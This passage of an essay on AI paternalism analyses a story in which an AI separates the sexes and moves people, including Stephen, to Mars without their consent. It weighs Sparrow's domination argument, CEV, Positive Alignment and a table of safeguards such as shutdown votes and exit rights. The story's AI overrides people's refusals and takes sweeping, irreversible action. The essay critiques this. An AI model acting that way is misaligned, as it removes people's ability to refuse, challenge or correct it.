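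Domination depends on what someone could do to you, so a benevolent dictator still dominates people he never harms. Laws needn't dominate anyone if citizens can challenge them and, in the end, remove the government. Sparrow thinks people couldn't challenge or remove a superintelligence, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. He also uses Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who survive only because an AI is kind would have reason to try to please it.

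On this view, separating the sexes was an abuse of power, but the AI had already wronged people by having so much power over them. Once the AI is gone, it can't dominate anyone, so, strangely, Stephen is freer in this respect on Mars than he would be on an ageless Earth with a kind AI watching over him. He would surely choose Earth anyway. This suggests that freedom from domination isn't all that matters, though it doesn't refute Sparrow, since people can give up freedom for other things.

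The argument is a serious problem for CEV. Yudkowsky says that humanity would never hand its destiny to an outside god, because the AI's instructions would come from people themselves. But he suggests that if somebody disagrees with the result, complete silence from the AI would be acceptable. He worries that people would stop thinking for themselves if the AI argued with them. For Sparrow, people are free only if they can challenge decisions and their challenges can affect the outcome. The AI in the story predicts every argument Stephen will make, but this gives him no power over what it does.

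Sparrow argues that we would be at the mercy of any AI that could hurt us if it wanted to, even one designed so that it could never want to act against our interests. He admits that this pushes the idea of domination to its limits, but he doubts that anyone could make such a desire impossible. Even if someone could, the AI's fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

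Not building it would certainly prevent Stephen's future, but it would also mean giving up the end of ageing or waiting much longer for it, so many people would die who might have lived. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but he regards this as a threat rather than a promise.

### When to overrule someone

The best case for some paternalism is that doing what people ask would sometimes kill them. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to warn him about a dangerous wish. Fred tells it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. He doesn't think people should overrule one another in the same way, since they are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. He thinks you should accept a friend's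 decision if they have heard your argument and still disagree.

He also defends some influence without consent, because it is a deep part of human life. Parents raise babies who never agreed to become adults, and most people would think it cruel to leave a baby's development to the baby's own wishes. It is therefore hard to object to all such influence without also objecting to raising children.

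These cases don't justify moving Stephen. Fred doesn't understand his wish, and a baby can't yet understand one, but the AI admits that Stephen isn't mistaken in any real sense. Fred's genie would prevent one irreversible disaster and leave the rest of his life to him, whereas the AI chose a whole new life for Stephen. Later thanks from Stephen wouldn't justify the move either, just as a patient's gratitude doesn't by itself show that a doctor was right to ignore a refusal. A sensible exception for emergencies would let an AI stop someone from drinking poison that they think is water, but not treat an ordinary marriage as an emergency.

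Researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind and other institutions have recently tried to explain how an AI could care about people's wellbeing without making them happier in ways they would have refused. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue that most alignment work tries to prevent harm, and that an AI could avoid every known harm without helping anybody to live well. They want AI systems that also support human flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as satisfaction.

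An AI that pursued flourishing would be a little closer to the one in the story, and Laukkonen and colleagues warn that their approach could turn into paternalism if a system steered everyone towards hidden ideas of the good life. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorizes an AI to help bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces the goals. People could also choose an AI that simply follows instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no company or government decides for everyone what flourishing is.

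By this standard, what the AI does in the story is plainly technocratic imposition. Guidance that Stephen consented to might even have helped his marriage, if he had asked an AI to remind him of his promises when he was tempted to break them.

The distinction is less helpful when a person's goals change. If Stephen authorized an AI to keep him faithful and later asked it to stop, the AI would have to decide whether to obey his earlier or his later request, as Anna had to with the Russian count. An AI that is good at getting consent could also get permission to guide people. The proposal suits a world with many competing AI systems, where someone who dislikes one can switch to another. It offers much less protection against a single superintelligence that no one can refuse, which is the situation Sparrow fears.

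The table compares what each safeguard would have done about the separated worlds and others like them.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | Plans that nearly everyone would refuse once they knew the facts, including ones the programmer never imagined | Approval that comes from "informing" people with a life that changes them; a minority whose reflective wishes differ |
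| Last judge | A future that looks wrong to a sensible person before it begins | A bad future that looks pleasant; it may also block a good one that looks shocking |
| Individual consent | Moving people by force or without telling them | Repeated requests, worsening alternatives, and losses caused by other people's choices |
| Shutdown when 90% object | Further changes by an AI that almost everyone hates | Everything the AI has already done, and any plan that fewer than 90% oppose |
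| Trial period or exit right | Being trapped in a life that people go on disliking | People who adapt before they can leave, and anything they can't get back by leaving |
| Not building a superintelligence | Domination by one, kind or unkind | The deaths and suffering that it might have prevented |
| Consented guidance from many AIs | One institution's idea of the good life being forced on everyone | Conflicts between a person's earlier and later goals, and an AI too powerful to refuse |
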